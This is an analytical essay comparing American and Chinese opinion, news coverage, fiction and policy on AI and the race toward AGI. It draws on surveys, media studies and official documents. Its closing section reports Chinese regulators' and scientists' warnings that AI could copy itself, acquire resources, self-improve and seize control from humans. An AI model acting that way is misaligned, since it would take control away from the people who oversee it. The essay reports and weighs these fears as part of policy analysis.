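Pew Research Center asked Americans directly about competition with China in a survey of 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026. The respondents came from its American Trends Panel, a standing group that it uses to represent the adult population. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% consider it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34% consider it somewhat important, and 22% consider it not too important or not important at all.

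Most Americans like the idea of their country leading in AI, but fewer than half feel strongly about it. The question also didn't mention any downsides, so someone who wants America to lead might still oppose a Manhattan Project for AGI or a data centre near their home.

When Pew asked which country was more advanced, 36% of respondents chose China, 12% chose the United States, 18% thought they were about equal, and 33% weren't sure. These answers don't match the narrow American lead that Kahl and Mitre see in the best models. But the question was about "developing AI" in general, and some respondents may have been thinking of robots or factories.

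One might expect the people who think China is ahead to be the keenest to win. Pew's figures point the other way:

| | Say China is more advanced | Say US leadership is extremely or very important |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 30% | 54% |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 43% | 34% |
| Men | 31% | 50% |
| Women | 41% | 36% |

These are group averages, so individual Democrats who think China is ahead may still care more about leading than other Democrats do. But the fear of falling behind doesn't explain the difference between the parties. A more likely explanation is that Republicans have repeatedly heard Trump say that America must dominate AI. Older people also care more about leading. Among those aged 65 and over, 56% think it is extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30, who have no memory of the Cold War.

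Many people in allied countries also think China is ahead. In June 2026 the London consultancy Public First published a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, not including China. Respondents in 11 of the countries saw China as the leader, and in Canada, Britain and France at least 40% thought it was outpacing the United States, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*. But respondents trusted Chinese AI less. More than 90% of all respondents believed AI would transform the world, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (2026).

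Trust in the two governments varies widely by country. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, the median share who trusted China to regulate AI effectively was 27%, compared with 37% for the United States and 53% for the European Union. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reported that people in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Malaysia and several other places trusted China more than the United States. Pew had surveyed 37 countries by then, so part of the change may come from the additional countries.

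### Beliefs about AI that surpasses people

None of these surveys asked about AGI, and people's opinions of current AI don't necessarily show what they think of AGI. Someone can like a translation app and fear superintelligence, or think that today's chatbots are useless and superintelligence is impossible.

In American surveys from around 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that 67% of adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people. The polling company YouGov found that 17% thought AI was very likely to cause human extinction, and another 27% thought this somewhat likely. Between 58% and 61% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, depending on how YouGov worded the question.

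More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and members of the public for predictions about AI. Stanford HAI reports that the two groups' forecasts of AI capabilities agreed in only 9% of cases. Where they disagreed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. Experts also put the chance of a transformative technological event by 2040 about 30 percentage points higher than the public did. Americans can therefore dislike AI and worry about extinction while expecting less from the technology than experts do.

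The best-known early Chinese survey came from the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It asked young and middle-aged students and scholars in AI-related fields, rather than the general public, about "strong AI", a term that covered AGI, human-level AI and superintelligence. About 76% believed strong AI could be achieved, but most of them didn't expect it before 2050. They answered before the recent jump in what models can do, so the dates in particular are now mainly of historical interest.

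Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities, in April 2024. They recruited the students on online forums open only to members of each university and paid them small sums. Like the wider Chinese public, the students were optimistic about AI, and 80% agreed that it would do society more good than harm.

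Corvino and Li took several questions from American surveys, so it's possible to compare the answers, with some care:

- **Intelligence.** Half of the students agreed that AI would eventually be more intelligent than humans, and 33% disagreed. This is lower than the American 67%, but Americans only had to call it "moderately likely", which is easier than agreeing that it will happen.
- **Extinction.** Only 17% agreed that AI might threaten the existence of the human race, and 64% disagreed. The wording closely followed YouGov's, where 44% of Americans had called extinction very or somewhat likely.
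- **A pause.** On a worldwide pause of at least six months, 35% of the students were in favour and 43% against. YouGov's American respondents had heard the question a year earlier, when an open letter calling for a pause was still in the news.

The students were less worried than American adults, but they weren't enthusiastic about a race. When Corvino and Li asked whether AI would develop safely without cooperation between the United States and China, 61% disagreed. When the students ranked the dangers of AI, existential risk received the second-most first-place votes, after surveillance. But they ranked AI last among possible causes of human extinction, after nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and natural disasters. Rethink Priorities had also found that AI ranked last in the United States. Students could think AI was unlikely to cause extinction and still consider extinction one of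 the worst things it could do.

The survey is still useful two years later because little has replaced it. But the students answered before DeepSeek released R1 and before Alibaba's chief executive called AGI a certainty. The newer Chinese surveys described above cover products, trust and work. Pollsters have not measured well what view, if any, the Chinese public has on whether China should race to AGI, and enthusiasm for AI products doesn't show what that view is.

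### How far to trust the Chinese figures

Surveys in China often reach people who are more urban, better educated and younger than the country as a whole. Stanford HAI warns of this in the Melbourne study, which was conducted online, and S&P Global interviewed only internet users. People without internet access may like AI less, or may have no opinion.

But a rough calculation suggests that offline people alone can't account for the gap with the United States. About 1.1 billion of China's 1.4 billion people use the internet, or a little under 80%. If Ipsos' 85% held only for people online, and nobody offline agreed, the national figure would be about 67%, still far above the American one. The calculation doesn't correct for the possibility that an online panel attracts the keenest internet users. In a partial check of their own, the Melbourne researchers found that differences between countries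 remained after they controlled for age and education.

Some commercial samples are worse. Sixth Tone reported a survey by the research arm of Soul, a Chinese social app, under the headline *Young Chinese Have Almost No Concerns About AI, Survey Finds*. Soul's respondents were mostly interested in making money with AI and feeling less lonely, perhaps because they were users of an app for meeting people. By contrast, S&P Global found that more than a third of Chinese adults in every age group somewhat agreed that AI could eliminate their jobs, not counting those who strongly agreed.

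The figures on how many people use AI are the least reliable. In CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, the Washington think tank collects surveys that contradict one another:

| Who was counted | China | United States | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations using generative AI, July 2024 | 83% | 65% | SAS and Coleman Parkes |
| Respondents in Greater China and North America using AI, March 2025 | 56% | 57% | McKinsey |
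| Working-age people using AI, November 2025 | 15.4% | 26.3% | Microsoft |

Microsoft's estimate is especially hard to reconcile with S&P Global's finding that most Chinese internet users, but only 46% of American ones, use generative AI. The two sources cover different populations, but that doesn't explain the gap. If more than half of Chinese internet users use AI, and almost 80% of people in China are online, then around 40% of the population should be using it, well over twice Microsoft's figure. Microsoft may be missing people who use Chinese apps such as DeepSeek and Doubao, the survey respondents may be unusually keen on technology, or both.

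Citigroup found that Chinese use of AI was still more personal than driven by employers and that formal workplace deployment remained limited, so high use at work doesn't mean that Chinese companies have reorganised around AI. The Melbourne study counted employees who use AI intentionally, which would include someone who writes emails with a chatbot on her own phone, even if her company had no AI at all.

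Another possible problem is that some people might hesitate to criticise AI to a stranger, because it is a national priority in China. If so, the true level of worry is higher than the surveys show. But people do admit to some worries. In a 2018 survey of 8,000 people, 76.3% told the state broadcaster CCTV and Tencent, one of the country's largest technology companies, that they saw certain forms of AI as a threat to their privacy, according to *The increasing use of artificial intelligence is stoking privacy concerns in China* (Soo, 2018). The students surveyed in 2024 named surveillance, a more sensitive subject in China than job losses, as their greatest concern about AI.

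So caution probably doesn't explain most of the optimism about products, but it could matter more for questions about the government. For example, 85% of the students agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI, and disagreeing might have seemed riskier than saying that a chatbot made mistakes. In the AI Index's chart of how far people trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the United States comes last with 31%, but the chart has no figure for China.

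### Enthusiasm, or fear of being left behind?

Qian thinks a better sample wouldn't fix the surveys' deeper problem. She argues that many Chinese people embrace AI because they fear what will happen to them if they don't, and that this fear goes back to the 1990s.

In those years the government let unprofitable state companies merge, restructure or collapse under the slogan "reduce headcount, increase efficiency". By the end of 1999 more than 24 million workers had lost jobs in the state sector. The industrial north-east was hit hardest. In Tiexi, a district of the city of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost their jobs, along with the housing, medical care, pensions and childcare that their work units had provided. Meanwhile the economy of the Pearl River Delta in the south grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001.

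Qian says many people concluded that those who failed had been lazy or slow, and that official language encouraged people to seize new opportunities before it was too late. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls this a "last bus" mentality, in which people expect to be left out for good if they miss the current opportunity. Learning English was one such opportunity around 2000, and learning to code was another in the 2010s. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses. In 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies for engineers to install an AI agent called OpenClaw on their phones.

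People who give the same survey answer can have very different attitudes to AI. Suppose two people in Shenyang agree with Ipsos' statement that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. Ipsos would count both as optimists. One is a designer who agrees because AI saves her an hour a day. The other is an accountant who expects AI to replace most of his office. He has paid for a course because he thinks the few who keep their jobs will be those who can use AI, and he agrees with the statement because that skill may save his job.

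The best question to ask the designer and the accountant would be whether they'd prefer a world in which nobody in their profession used AI. The designer would say no because she would lose her extra hour, while the accountant would say yes because nobody could then overtake him. Their answers would differ because the question removes the pressure to keep up with other people. Asking whether they are afraid for their jobs would also help, but less, since the designer might be a little afraid too.

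Acceptance of AI and worry about it overlap in the existing data. In the Melbourne study, 92% of Chinese respondents accepted or approved of AI and 67% were concerned about it, so at least 59% must have been in both groups. The 92% may also include people who accept AI but would not have chosen it.

This supports Qian's claim that optimism and fear go together in China, but it's much weaker support for her claim about where the fear comes from. S&P Global found that Chinese people aged 55 and over are the most afraid for their jobs, which fits her account well, since they were already adults during the layoffs. However, older people may simply find it harder to retrain, and a sample of 1,000 leaves relatively few people in each age group.

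The main problem with Qian's historical explanation is that people in Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore are also among the most optimistic about AI in Ipsos' surveys, and they didn't go through China's state-sector layoffs. Something these countries share with China, such as recent memories of technology making life better, may explain much of the enthusiasm. Qian accepts that this is part of the explanation in China, where the high-speed rail network grew from nothing in 2003 to 50,000 kilometres in 2025. A survey comparing the old industrial north-east with the Pearl River Delta would test her idea better than a national average. If she is right about the layoffs, people in the north-east should be more likely to use AI out of fear, although she thinks the mentality has since spread across the country.

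### Does public opinion constrain policy?

American public opinion hasn't had much visible effect on federal AI policy. In the Civic Health and Institutions Project's 2025 survey of all 50 states, 41% of respondents nationwide said the federal government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 27% said it would go too far. Worry about too little regulation was more common in every state. The White House nevertheless published a plan that July to remove rules that might slow AI down.

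Chip exports are another example. In a poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, published no later than 2024, 71% of American adults disapproved of Nvidia selling high-performance chips to China, and 18% approved. Among Republicans, 78% disapproved. Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in December 2025 anyway. Opinion may have changed by then, but only a very large shift would have made the decision popular.

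One reason may be that few voters have settled views on AI policy, and politicians have less to fear from opinions that aren't firm. About a third of Americans in the 50-state survey weren't sure what they thought about federal regulation, and the same share told Pew they didn't know which country was ahead. Answers also vary with the wording. In 2025, 31% of Americans told Ipsos they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, but 44% told Pew they trusted it to do so effectively.

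The race narrative has more support, especially among Trump's voters. But Trump's officials put "Winning the Race" at the top of their plan eleven months before Pew's poll, so the poll can't show that voters pushed them towards it. Republicans may instead have taken the goal from Trump, although fewer Democrats seem to have taken it from Biden.

Americans may have more influence as users than as voters. The White House complained in 2025 that organisations were slow to adopt AI, but an executive order cannot make patients trust an AI diagnosis. According to Qian, some American analysts already see the domestic backlash against AI as a strategic weakness and envy China for having a public more willing to accept AI.

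In China people can't vote the leadership out, and officials help shape what the public hears. Students who want the government to regulate AI are asking for something it already does, so their agreement with its policy isn't evidence that they influence it. If AI destroyed many jobs, Beijing might respond as it did to the layoffs of the 1990s. The government continued its reforms even though 7 to 9 million people lost their jobs in nearly every year from 1998 to 2000. It set up re-employment centres, gave tax breaks to companies that hired laid-off workers and introduced a minimum income for city residents, but much of this support was inadequate or never arrived. Chinese leaders have good reason to worry about AI and jobs, with youth unemployment already close to 17%, but this precedent suggests they would sooner compensate people than slow down.

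Officials can't fully direct the enthusiasm either. The government repeatedly warned that OpenClaw was a security risk, but people kept installing it. In January 2026 state media remade "New Boy", a hopeful 1999 pop song about Windows 98, as "New Bot", a song about AI and robots, but it didn't become a hit. Qian concludes that the rush to use AI is less of a strategic advantage than Americans think, because frightened people waste money, fall for scams and ignore warnings. That seems right about the quality of adoption, but a government that mainly wants more people using AI by 2027 may not care why they use it.

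## News, social media and fiction

In early 2026 ByteDance released Seedance 2.0, an AI tool that makes realistic video clips. After a clip that seemed to show Brad Pitt fighting Tom Cruise spread online, Hollywood writers and filmmakers said their jobs were fast becoming obsolete. In China, shares in short-video companies surged, and the director Jia Zhangke posted a film in which he discusses moviemaking with an AI version of himself. Jia wrote that he wasn't worried, because films had coexisted with new technology from the beginning. The Star's *Where are China's AI doomers?*, a reprint of a New York Times article, uses these reactions to ask why so few people in China seem afraid of AI.

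The article gives several reasons. Chinese people encounter AI constantly, in driverless taxis, hotel robots and shopping apps, and most of the leading Chinese models are free. The government promotes AI as a remedy for an ageing workforce and unequal health care. Censors have removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, and China doesn't allow independent labour unions, which have been among AI's loudest critics in the West. Some parents let their children use AI toys because they trust the state to keep out anything harmful. Afra Wang pointed to how quickly life changed for her grandmother, who once walked five hours to buy a clock and now has a Xiaomi phone and is addicted to online shopping.

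Some of the difference between American and Chinese reactions to Seedance may come from who was speaking, though. The Americans quoted were people whose work it might replace, while many of the Chinese reactions came from investors and people proud that a Chinese product had impressed foreigners. Chinese creators who also stood to lose from the tool sounded more like Hollywood. Feng Ji, the founder of a leading video-game developer, warned of "unprecedented challenges" for intellectual property law.

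### How newspapers write about AI

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared newspapers more systematically. They collected 12,924 English-language articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and had two language models state the moral of each story. North American articles about AI stressed risk, greed and bias, and had less to say about progress and cooperation than articles elsewhere. But North American papers were also gloomier about other subjects:

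| Estimated share of articles that are negative | North America | The other three regions |
|---|---|---|
| Articles about AI | 33.1% | 12.8–14.7% |
| Other articles | 40.8% | 14.9–24.5% |

Piper and Pearman conclude that a general habit of negative reporting accounts for much of North America's caution about AI. When they compared articles of the same tone, North America's lead in cautionary morals fell from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0.

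This explanation works less well for China than for the other regions. Among articles with the same tone, the difference between North America and the Middle East almost disappeared, but the odds of a cautionary moral were still about 35% lower in the Chinese papers than in the North American ones. Adjusting for tone may also hide some of the difference in attitudes that the researchers were trying to explain. They measured tone by asking the models whether a story represented AI positively or negatively, and a story that portrays AI badly will usually have a cautionary moral. It's unclear how the models answered this question when an article was about something other than AI.

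The study's Chinese sources are the South China Morning Post and China Daily, two English-language papers with many foreign readers, so its results are weak evidence of what most Chinese people read.

*Contending Frames*, a CSET study (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020 and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. It looked for four ways of presenting AI: as a competition between countries, a source of killer robots, a threat to jobs or an economic gold rush. Most of the AI articles used none of the four. Competition was the most common, with 1,702 occurrences, but it appeared in only 1.3% of the AI articles published in 2020.

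Even the figure of 1,702 overstates how much Americans were reading about a race with China. The researchers searched for "AI" within 20 characters of words such as "battle" or "rivalry", which also picks up competition between companies. More than a fifth of the occurrences came from PR Newswire, which distributes press releases.

An earlier study, CSET's *Mainframes*, examined why people use this language in about 4,000 articles from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs. Most articles that mentioned competition did so only to describe the state of the world. The Americans who most often invoked competition to argue for a change came from technology companies, the Senate and the Defense Department. Before ChatGPT, then, the race narrative was fairly rare in American news but common among people who could influence policy. Both studies are too old to show how far it has spread since.

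### "AI nationalism" in the Senate

In 2023 and 2024, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings on the oversight of AI. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed the 15 hours of testimony and found that industry witnesses and senators shared three beliefs: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies were building it in line with the country's interests and values.

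Leach calls the third idea "AI nationalism", and those who expressed it often contrasted the United States with China. Rijul Gupta, the chief executive of DeepMedia AI, advised senators against "the Chinese model approach" to regulation, which he considered state-driven and harmful. Senator Chris Coons worried that China was building the Communist Party's values into its AI, and wanted American AI to strengthen open markets and democracy. William Dally of Nvidia wanted senators to balance security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead".

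These speakers described a contest between two systems, which doesn't require the winner-take-all claim. Some predictions were more dramatic. The computer scientist Stuart Russell estimated that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, and Senator Richard Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. Blumenthal still expected no pause in development, because he saw a "gold rush" under way.

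Leach argues that senators took these ideas from the industry, but her examples don't show that order. Coons spoke at the first hearing and Gupta at the fifth. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that there was no way to put the genie in the bottle, and Dally used the same image at the third. Senators may have heard these ideas from companies before the hearings began. The testimony is good evidence of a shared vocabulary, but not of where it came from.

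Leach also looked specifically for ideas that favour the industry or rest on a belief in progress, so she can't say how often senators expressed other views. Her count of industry witnesses is uncertain. She writes that ten of sixteen participants represented the industry, although 21 people testified. Her table also puts Yoshua Bengio partly under "Tech Industry", even though he is a university researcher who signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause.

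### What Chinese writers and users say

Chinese commentators write about competition too. In August 2026 China Daily ran an English article by Shen and Dong, two researchers at Renmin University in Beijing. In the Chinese version, *前沿大模型差距仅2.7%!中美AI竞争已并跑* ("The gap between frontier models is only 2.7%! China and the US are now level in AI"), Shen and Dong (2026) wrote that whether a country seizes the opportunities of AI directly determines its place in future global competition. A White House official could have written the same, but Shen and Dong also called for healthy competition and more cooperation. Caixin's *America and China's Two-Track AI Race* (2025) describes a contest between two forms of modernity.

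Other writers accept the competition and blame Americans for making it hostile. Lü's *在良性竞争中共同拓展AI边界* ("Expanding the boundaries of AI together through healthy competition") presents America's pursuit of general capabilities and China's emphasis on applications as complementary, and criticises "zero-sum thinking" in Washington. People's Daily Online's *AI for Good* dismisses warnings about Chinese AI as a new version of the "China threat" narrative. These examples don't show how common each view is.

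In *Contested Chinese dreams of AI?*, Zeng, Chan and Schäfer (2022) compared how People's Daily Online and public WeChat articles discussed AI, using 140,000 articles from 2015 to 2018. They expected WeChat writers to challenge the official account of AI, but found the two "surprisingly similar". Companies and government bodies dominated both, and most articles praised AI's economic potential, with little critical debate.

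This could mean that WeChat users agreed with the government, or that censors had removed those who didn't. Companies may also have written much of the material to promote their own products, which would fit industry's prominence in the findings. The study can't separate these explanations, and it covers a period when few people had used a capable chatbot.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents*, studied ordinary users more directly. They collected 753,807 American tweets and 199,089 posts from Weibo, a similar Chinese site, that mentioned chatbots or voice assistants between July 2017 and January 2023. Software then grouped the posts by topic:

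| What the posts were about | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the assistant to do a task | 44.2% | 10.9% |
| Chatting, joking or flirting with it | 3.7% | 16.8% |
| Experiences and opinions | 17.3% | 34.3% |
| Political issues | 2.2% | 0% |

Chinese users mostly associated the assistants with positive words, while Americans were more ambivalent. In both countries, people felt better about assistants that seemed warm.

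The zero for politics means that none of the groups of Chinese posts was mainly political, though some individual posts may have been. The percentages exclude more than half of the posts in each country, because the software did not assign them a topic. Liu and colleagues gathered the Chinese posts through Weibo's search function, which presumably couldn't find posts that censors had already deleted. All but the last two months of posts predate ChatGPT, so many are about assistants such as Siri and Alexa.

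### AI in general, not AGI

These media studies cover AI in general or, in Liu and colleagues' case, chatbots and voice assistants, and none measured how often journalists or users discuss AGI. No study seems to have compared coverage of AGI or superintelligence in English and Chinese, so claims that one country's media are full of talk about AGI and the other's ignore it are based on impressions.

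Recent research only partly fills the gap. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares reporting on AI risks in six countries, including the United States but not China. It finds that left- and right-leaning American outlets emphasise different risks, so "the American media" is too broad a category. *Why They Disagree* (2025) classifies public arguments about AI risk made by people such as Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio. Existential risk was the most polarised topic, with 106 pessimistic conclusions and 87 optimistic ones. A similar collection of Chinese arguments would show whether Chinese commentators disagree less about existential risk or just discuss it less.

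A bilingual study would be difficult because *tongyong rengong zhineng* is ambiguous, as "superintelligence" has been since September 2026. A keyword search for either term would also return articles about today's AI, so researchers would have to read a large sample and decide what each writer meant.

### Films, fiction and philosophy

A popular explanation for American fear of AI is that Americans grew up with films such as *The Terminator*, in which a military computer tries to exterminate humanity. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites some evidence that such films reach people. In one American survey, 58% of respondents said they got information about AI from films, television and social media, and in a 2016 poll only 19% had seen none of several well-known AI films. The paper also cites Stephen Cave and others, who argue that English-speaking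 countries tend to tell either utopian or dystopian stories about AI.

News coverage doesn't fit this explanation very well. In CSET's search, killer robots were the rarest of the four themes both overall and in 2020, even though the search terms included "existential risk" and "threat to humanity". The theme peaked in 2015, when the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was especially active, and rose again in 2017, possibly because of *Slaughterbots*, a viral short film about autonomous weapons. So a film can draw attention to a danger, but *The Terminator* came out in 1984 and can't by itself explain why worry rises in some years and falls in others. Films may instead shape what people picture once something else has made them worry. Kelley and colleagues also cite a study that found consistently more optimism than pessimism about AI in the New York Times.

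Chinese fiction also has rebellious machines. In *The Wandering Earth* (2019), a huge Chinese box-office hit, the AI that runs a space station obstructs a last attempt to save the planet, and an astronaut sets it on fire. In the 2023 prequel, the same AI claims to have engineered earlier disasters. In a much older story from the *Liezi*, a Daoist classic, an inventor shows a king a mechanical man that sings, dances and winks at the king's concubines. The furious king threatens to execute the inventor, who saves himself by taking the machine apart to show that it is only leather, wood and glue. Chinese audiences can enjoy stories about dangerous machines, but finding out whether they see fewer of them than Americans do would require a systematic count.

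Bing Song of the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, has a more ambitious explanation. She argues that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism treat constant change as normal and do not place people above the rest of nature. A being more intelligent than humans might seem less threatening to people raised with these ideas than to people who believe that humans are meant to rule the world. Song contributed a chapter to *Imagining AI* (2023), a collection edited by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal on how different cultures picture intelligent machines.

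Her argument is more relevant to AGI than most of the media studies because it concerns machines that surpass people. It also fits the low level of worry about extinction among the Beijing students surveyed in 2024. But philosophical traditions are varied enough to support the opposite conclusion. A Chinese opponent of AI could cite the *Zhuangzi*, another Daoist classic, in which a gardener refuses to use a simple device for drawing water because he thinks people who rely on machines develop machine-like hearts.

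International comparisons are a bigger problem for the philosophical explanation. Indian and Middle Eastern newspapers were also much less negative about AI than North American ones, and surveys find that people in Indonesia and Malaysia, which are mostly Muslim, are among the most optimistic. Confucian and Daoist thought can't explain these cases. It might still help explain attitudes in China, particularly how scholars think about superintelligence, but it seems largely unnecessary for explaining why people like AI products.

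### Censorship, promotion and growth

Censorship limits what Chinese people can learn about AI's failures. When censors delete posts about a self-driving crash, they remove evidence that might make people more cautious. State media have also compared worries about taxi drivers' jobs to those of the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines in the 19th century. Without independent unions, drivers have no organisation to respond on their behalf.

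Censors leave room for some criticism and mockery of AI. Chinese outlets have published dozens of investigations into how AI affects people's lives and work, according to Sixth Tone's *How Does Chinese Media Write About AI?*. *Scrutinizing Algorithms*, an academic study of Chinese journalism, finds that reporters have some opportunities to cover AI critically despite authoritarian rule. ChinAI's *Artificial Challenged Intelligence* translates a list of AI failures by a humour blogger with more than 30 million followers on Weibo. The title puns on the Chinese words for "intelligence" and "intellectual disability".

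In 2017, the year of the national AI plan, the Party's own newspaper, People's Daily, also attacked the news app Toutiao for letting an algorithm choose stories purely by how much attention they would attract. The China Story's *Arguing with Robots* calls the attack surprising, given how upbeat the government was about AI. But a Chinese user told its author that he liked the app mainly because it filtered state media out of his news, which gives the Party an obvious reason to dislike it. Criticizing a company or a product therefore seems much safer than criticizing the national effort to spread AI, though reporters can't always know what is allowed.

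Censorship thus explains the shortage of prominent Chinese AI pessimists better than it explains public optimism, since silencing critics does not necessarily make people like AI. State promotion probably does more to create enthusiasm, especially together with free products that people find useful. Its effect is hard to measure separately because the government, companies and newspapers have all been praising AI for a decade.

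Recent growth is the explanation that applies most widely, since it also fits India and much of South-East Asia. openDemocracy's *China's AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* adds a specifically Chinese one, the memory of the "Century of Humiliation" at the hands of foreign powers. Howard Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers addicted to American technology recalled the Opium Wars, in which Britain forced China to accept the opium trade. This memory helps explain why Chinese people treat the founders of Huawei and DeepSeek as heroes, but is less useful for explaining why someone trusts a medical chatbot.

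If Chinese optimism about AI comes mainly from economic growth, it should weaken as the economy slows, starting with young people who can't find good jobs. If it comes from very old ideas about humans and nature, a few bad years shouldn't make much difference. The survey evidence is mixed. Anxiety about AI seems to be rising in China, but the people most afraid for their jobs are the oldest, who have seen the most growth.

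## Fear of losing control of AI in each country

Since September 2024, Chinese regulators have warned in writing that AI might one day try to take control from people. This is hard to reconcile with the common claim that Americans see AI as a possible power in its own right while Chinese people see only a tool. The claim doesn't describe Americans well either, since scientists and AI companies have given the loudest American warnings and Trump has dismissed them.

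### What Chinese regulators wrote

The first official warning is in the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet and AI regulator. In the official English version, the committee described a risk of AI acquiring resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and "attempting to seize control from humans". The Chinese original is more tentative. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) translates it as a possibility that is "not ruled out".

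TC260 listed this risk last, under ethics. The only technical remedy it matched to the risk was emergency controls for AI in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure. These might help a hospital switch off a faulty system, but they wouldn't do much about AI that had copied itself onto servers elsewhere.

In the second version, from September 2025, TC260 took loss of control more seriously and made preventing it a governing principle. It now thought that AI might make sudden "leaps" in intelligence and then compete with people for control, according to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025). In a new appendix, TC260 called for humans to "retain the final decision-making authority", as Sheehan and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment note in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). TC260 also suggested circuit breakers and one-click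 controls for extreme situations.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026, says that AI is already starting to speed up its own development through recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether it outruns their ability to predict and control it. A single paragraph calls AI a technical tool for raising productivity and also says that it might escape human control, so the committee apparently saw no contradiction between the two.

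The Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong*, can be misleading because it covers much more than a machine with its own aims. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University, finds that Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of the term. TC260 also used "loss of control" in the 2024 framework for failures in systems such as self-driving cars, and in 2025 for terrorists getting weapons knowledge from a model. Counting how often Chinese officials use the phrase would therefore exaggerate their fear of AI acting on its own aims. Passages about AI seizing control are better evidence of that fear because they can't refer to ordinary malfunctions.

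### Xi Jinping and the scientists

In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden agreed that nuclear weapons must always stay under human control. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), Sun Chenghao describes this as a clear red line for military AI. But someone who thought of AI purely as a tool could have agreed to it, since it is a bad idea to connect an unreliable tool to a nuclear arsenal.

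At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said more broadly that AI should "always remain under human control" (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). The conference has an international audience, so he was partly speaking to foreigners. But two months later, TC260 used what looks like the same phrase in its principles for Chinese developers and officials, which suggests that the committee took it as guidance.

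Some Chinese scientists have been much blunter. Zeng Yi has said that a future superintelligence "may see humans as humans see ants today". He asked why a superintelligence should be kind to us if we can't be kind to other forms of life. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, joined Western scientists in signing a 2024 statement that AI could pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes".

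Both statements appear in Wasil and Durgin (2024), *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, which compares what experts and policymakers in the two countries had said in public. Wasil and Durgin found that experts in both countries worried about AGI, intelligence explosions (extremely fast self-improvement) and AI escaping human control. For example, computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic by default.

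Wasil and Durgin's comparison is good evidence that these fears existed in China by 2024, but it doesn't show how common they were. They searched specifically for statements acknowledging extreme risks, and would probably have found some in any country with a large AI industry. They described the Chinese scholars who worried about existential risk as an influential minority. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua has since written that many of the experts she meets in unofficial talks between the two countries share similar concerns. However, people who attend talks on AI safety are probably more worried than most of their colleagues.

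### American warnings, from 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published the best-known American warning about AI, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement didn't call for anyone to stop developing AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did the Chinese researcher Zeng Yi.

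In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported it. The statement didn't call for a ban on AI in general, so someone could sign it and still want better chatbots and medical software.

In July 2026 employees of AI companies called for slower AI development in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *China slams Anthropic CEO's call to slow AI as 'hostile' & 'groundless'*. His first concern was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to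 build its successors.

Some of Amodei's researchers were more pessimistic. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay. The executives had agreed in 2023 that AI was dangerous, and some of them were now saying that their industry should slow down.

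Amodei's essay was also about beating China. He wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world (quoted in The News International, *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026). He asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026).

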